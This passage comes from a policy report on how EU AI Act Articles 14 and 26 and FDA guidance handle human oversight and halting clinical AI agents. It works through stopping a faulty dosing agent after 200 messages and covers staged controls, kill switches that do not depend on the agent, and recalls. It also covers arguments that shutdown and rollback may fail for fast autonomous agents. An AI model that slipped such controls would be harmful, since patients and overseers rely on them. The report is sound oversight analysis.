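Clause (d) covers overriding a single output. In a European hospital, it would let a nurse in Adam Hart's position disregard the sepsis flag, but it wouldn't protect the nurse from a superior who orders the fluids anyway.

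Clause (e) covers stopping the system, but the article doesn't define a safe state, which could be a preset dose for an insulin pump or a staffed inbox for prescription renewals.

### What Article 26 asks of hospitals

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who is responsible for an agent but can't pause it would not meet this standard.

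The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national regulator "without undue delay". It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

A hospital therefore doesn't have to wait for proof or an injured patient before suspending a system, which is a strength of the article. But the article doesn't mention partial suspension, such as stopping renewals only for patients with outside specialists. It also has no exception for a system that would be more dangerous to switch off than to keep running with its fault. A hospital that depends on its sepsis alerts might be slow to admit they are risky if it thinks it would then have to switch them all off.

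*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act demands too little of deployers. The provider must design and describe oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues see no clear duty for the deployer to put complex ones in place. This may be slightly harsh, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions. Article 26 also leaves them free to organise their own resources for implementing the provider's measures, which would be odd if they could skip those measures altogether. But a hospital's lawyers could still argue that it has no clear duty to implement complex measures, so a provider that thinks its agent needs a nurse on call at night should write that into the instructions.

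### Which clinical systems are high-risk, and from when

A clinical system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It may also have one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI to be high-risk, including diagnostic tools and decision support. They put symptom checkers on hospital websites and chatbots that give general health information in a lower category, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. If they are right, the man with the drooping face could be typing to a system that the law does not require to have a stop button or an overseer.

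However, the category depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, and a symptom checker that tells people how urgently they need care could well be a medical device. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would also make it harder to avoid the rules with a disclaimer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider of a general-purpose system would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

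Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Clinical system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Emergency triage software and other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
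| Appointment schedulers and general health chatbots | Usually never |

Even then, a company that has lawfully put a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but it gives vendors a reason to put off safety redesigns. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying model, as the AMIE team did halfway through the Boston study, would count as a significant change.

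The requirements for medical devices may change again. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the Act's own requirements. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. Hospitals' duties are therefore more settled than manufacturers', but in an EU-commissioned study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared.

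### Stopping an agent after 200 messages and 30 orders

Suppose a hospital's agent adjusts doses of a blood thinner according to patients' kidney tests. It starts at 9:00, sends five messages a minute telling patients their new dose, and changes the prescription for anyone who needs a different tablet. At 9:40, a pharmacist notices that it is using last year's test results. A nurse with the authority to stop the agent does so at once. By then it has sent 200 messages and changed 30 prescriptions.

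| | What the halt does | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the agent hasn't sent | Prevents them | Work out the right doses |
| 200 sent messages | Nothing | Correct them and find out who has already changed dose |
| 18 new prescriptions waiting at pharmacies | Nothing | Cancel them |
| 9 new prescriptions that patients have collected | Nothing | Phone the patients and replace the tablets |
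| 3 cancellations of old prescriptions, with no replacement sent yet | Leaves the patients without a prescription | Restore the old prescription or write a new one |

The halt endangers the three patients in the last row, because the agent stopped between cancelling one prescription and sending the next. To reach a safe state, the software would have to finish or undo any half-completed changes before it halts, or at least give the nurse a list of them.

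Four nurses would need three hours and 20 minutes to phone all 200 patients, at four minutes a call. That is soon enough for patients who take their next tablet in the evening, but not for those who take it at ten in the morning. A correction by text would go out within a minute, though some patients wouldn't read it. The hospital should probably text everyone, ask for a reply and phone those who don't answer, starting with the patients who had the largest dose changes.

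Clause (d) of Article 14 mentions reversing an output, which would cover cancelling the 18 prescriptions at the pharmacies, but staff can't reverse a tablet that a patient has already swallowed. The logs would help staff find the patients, but a duty to keep logs for six months doesn't ensure that a nurse can get a phone list from them in ten minutes.

Each minute of delay adds five messages, so taking 20 minutes to find someone with authority would have added 100. Neither article specifies how soon a person must be able to respond, how quickly the software must halt or how soon staff must repair the damage. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, which is a good argument for night cover if the agent works at night. But this rule covers the system's design and doesn't clearly oblige a hospital to have anyone on duty.

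EU lawmakers do set deadlines elsewhere. Article 26 gives police at most 48 hours to seek authorisation for certain biometric searches and requires them to stop "with immediate effect" if they don't get it.

It is reasonable not to set one time limit for every high-risk system, because the Act covers both software that sorts job applications and software that doses blood thinners. A better rule would require the provider to measure how long a stop takes and the hospital to compare its own response time with the time to harm. The FDA already recommends a similar comparison for devices that adjust treatment automatically. The EU's technical standards, which Gardhouse and colleagues say were due by the end of 2026, would be a sensible place for this rule.

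### Whether an emergency switch can work

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency switches and rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) will work well for agents. They argue that someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger a shutdown, but an agent working on its own in new situations will meet events nobody foresaw. Rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an agent's actions may be irreversible. They add that agents can act too fast for people to follow, and that close oversight removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

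The objection to switches applies mainly to automatic ones. The pharmacist in the example needed only the chance to notice the problem and a way to reach someone who could stop the agent, not a rule about outdated kidney tests. The objection to rollback is harder to answer, as the nine collected prescriptions show. But a clinical agent usually has a short list of permitted actions, so a hospital can work out beforehand which ones it can undo and for how long.

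Hospitals have reason to intervene in stages instead of relying on one stop button at the end. A nurse could approve the first 20 messages before the agent sends any. If half of all messages contain a given error, at least one of those 20 will almost certainly contain it. If only one in 50 does, the chance falls to about 33% (1 − 0.98^20), so the hospital also needs later checks.

The software could then hold each message for 30 minutes before sending it. In the example, only the 50 messages from the first ten minutes would have gone out by 9:40, and the stop would have blocked the other 150. A half-hour delay makes almost no difference for a routine dose change, but it would be dangerous for advice about a stroke.

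Staff also need options short of a full shutdown. They could slow the agent, pause it for one drug, or block it from placing orders while still letting it answer questions. At least one of these controls should work without relying on the agent. For example, the hospital could cancel the agent's login to the pharmacy system, which would stop new orders even if the agent had frozen.

More stages do have drawbacks. Each approval adds to the workload that makes reviewers careless, and a nurse who must choose quickly between five controls may pick the wrong one. A simple default would help, such as pausing all new actions whenever the nurse isn't sure.

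### The FDA's test for software that advises

The United States has no general federal law like Article 14. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January, which replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

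To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous glucose reading. It must work with medical information, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

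Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the last criterion, because the professional probably won't have time for that review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. This concern about time is close to the timing condition for a stop.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the first January version, notes that the FDA still hadn't defined "time-critical". The agency's examples give a rough idea of what the term means. The left column lists tools on which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules, provided they meet the other conditions, and the right column lists tools that remain under its oversight.

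| Time to review | Too urgent to review |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Care options for chronic low back pain | Care options for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time readings |

By this logic, an alarm that predicts sepsis within six hours would probably remain a device.

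For the review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language what data it uses and how its makers developed and tested it. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. A tool that recommended renewing lisinopril after its search of the pharmacy database failed would have to show the doctor that the search had failed.

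These requirements are useful, but they address only whether a doctor could review the advice, not whether doctors actually do. In the message simulation, the doctors could check every draft and still missed most of the errors. The guidance also doesn't limit how many recommendations a doctor may have to review in an hour.

An agent that renews a prescription before any clinician sees it can't qualify for the exemption, because it isn't supporting a professional's decision. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients also counts as a device. But the guidance covers which software the FDA regulates, not how to supervise an agent that acts, who should be able to stop it or how quickly. The FDA can also choose not to enforce its rules. In Utah, where it has signalled a hands-off approach, the most direct legal way to stop Doctronic's agent is for the state to end the company's agreement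 by email.

### Recall as a stop

If an agent counts as a device, a recall is the usual way to deal with a dangerous fault. The company may take the product back or correct it where it is, for example with a software update or new instructions.

The company usually starts the recall itself, writing to hospitals or patients to tell them what to do. If the recall is meant to reduce a risk to health, the company must report it to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA assigns the recall to one of three classes according to the danger and checks that the company follows through. The FDA can order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious injury or death, but it rarely does.

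A recall letter may reach users within days, a public notice may follow weeks later, and the FDA may not close the recall for months or years. For the Tandem Mobi pump, the FDA's announcement came 28 days after the date of the company's injury count, though some customers may have received the company's letter sooner.

In the Control-IQ+ software recall, wearers had to read the message and turn off the algorithm themselves. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers could act much faster, disabling a faulty version for every hospital within minutes and sending the letters afterwards. That would protect patients from new errors, but every hospital would need its fallback at the same moment, possibly without warning.
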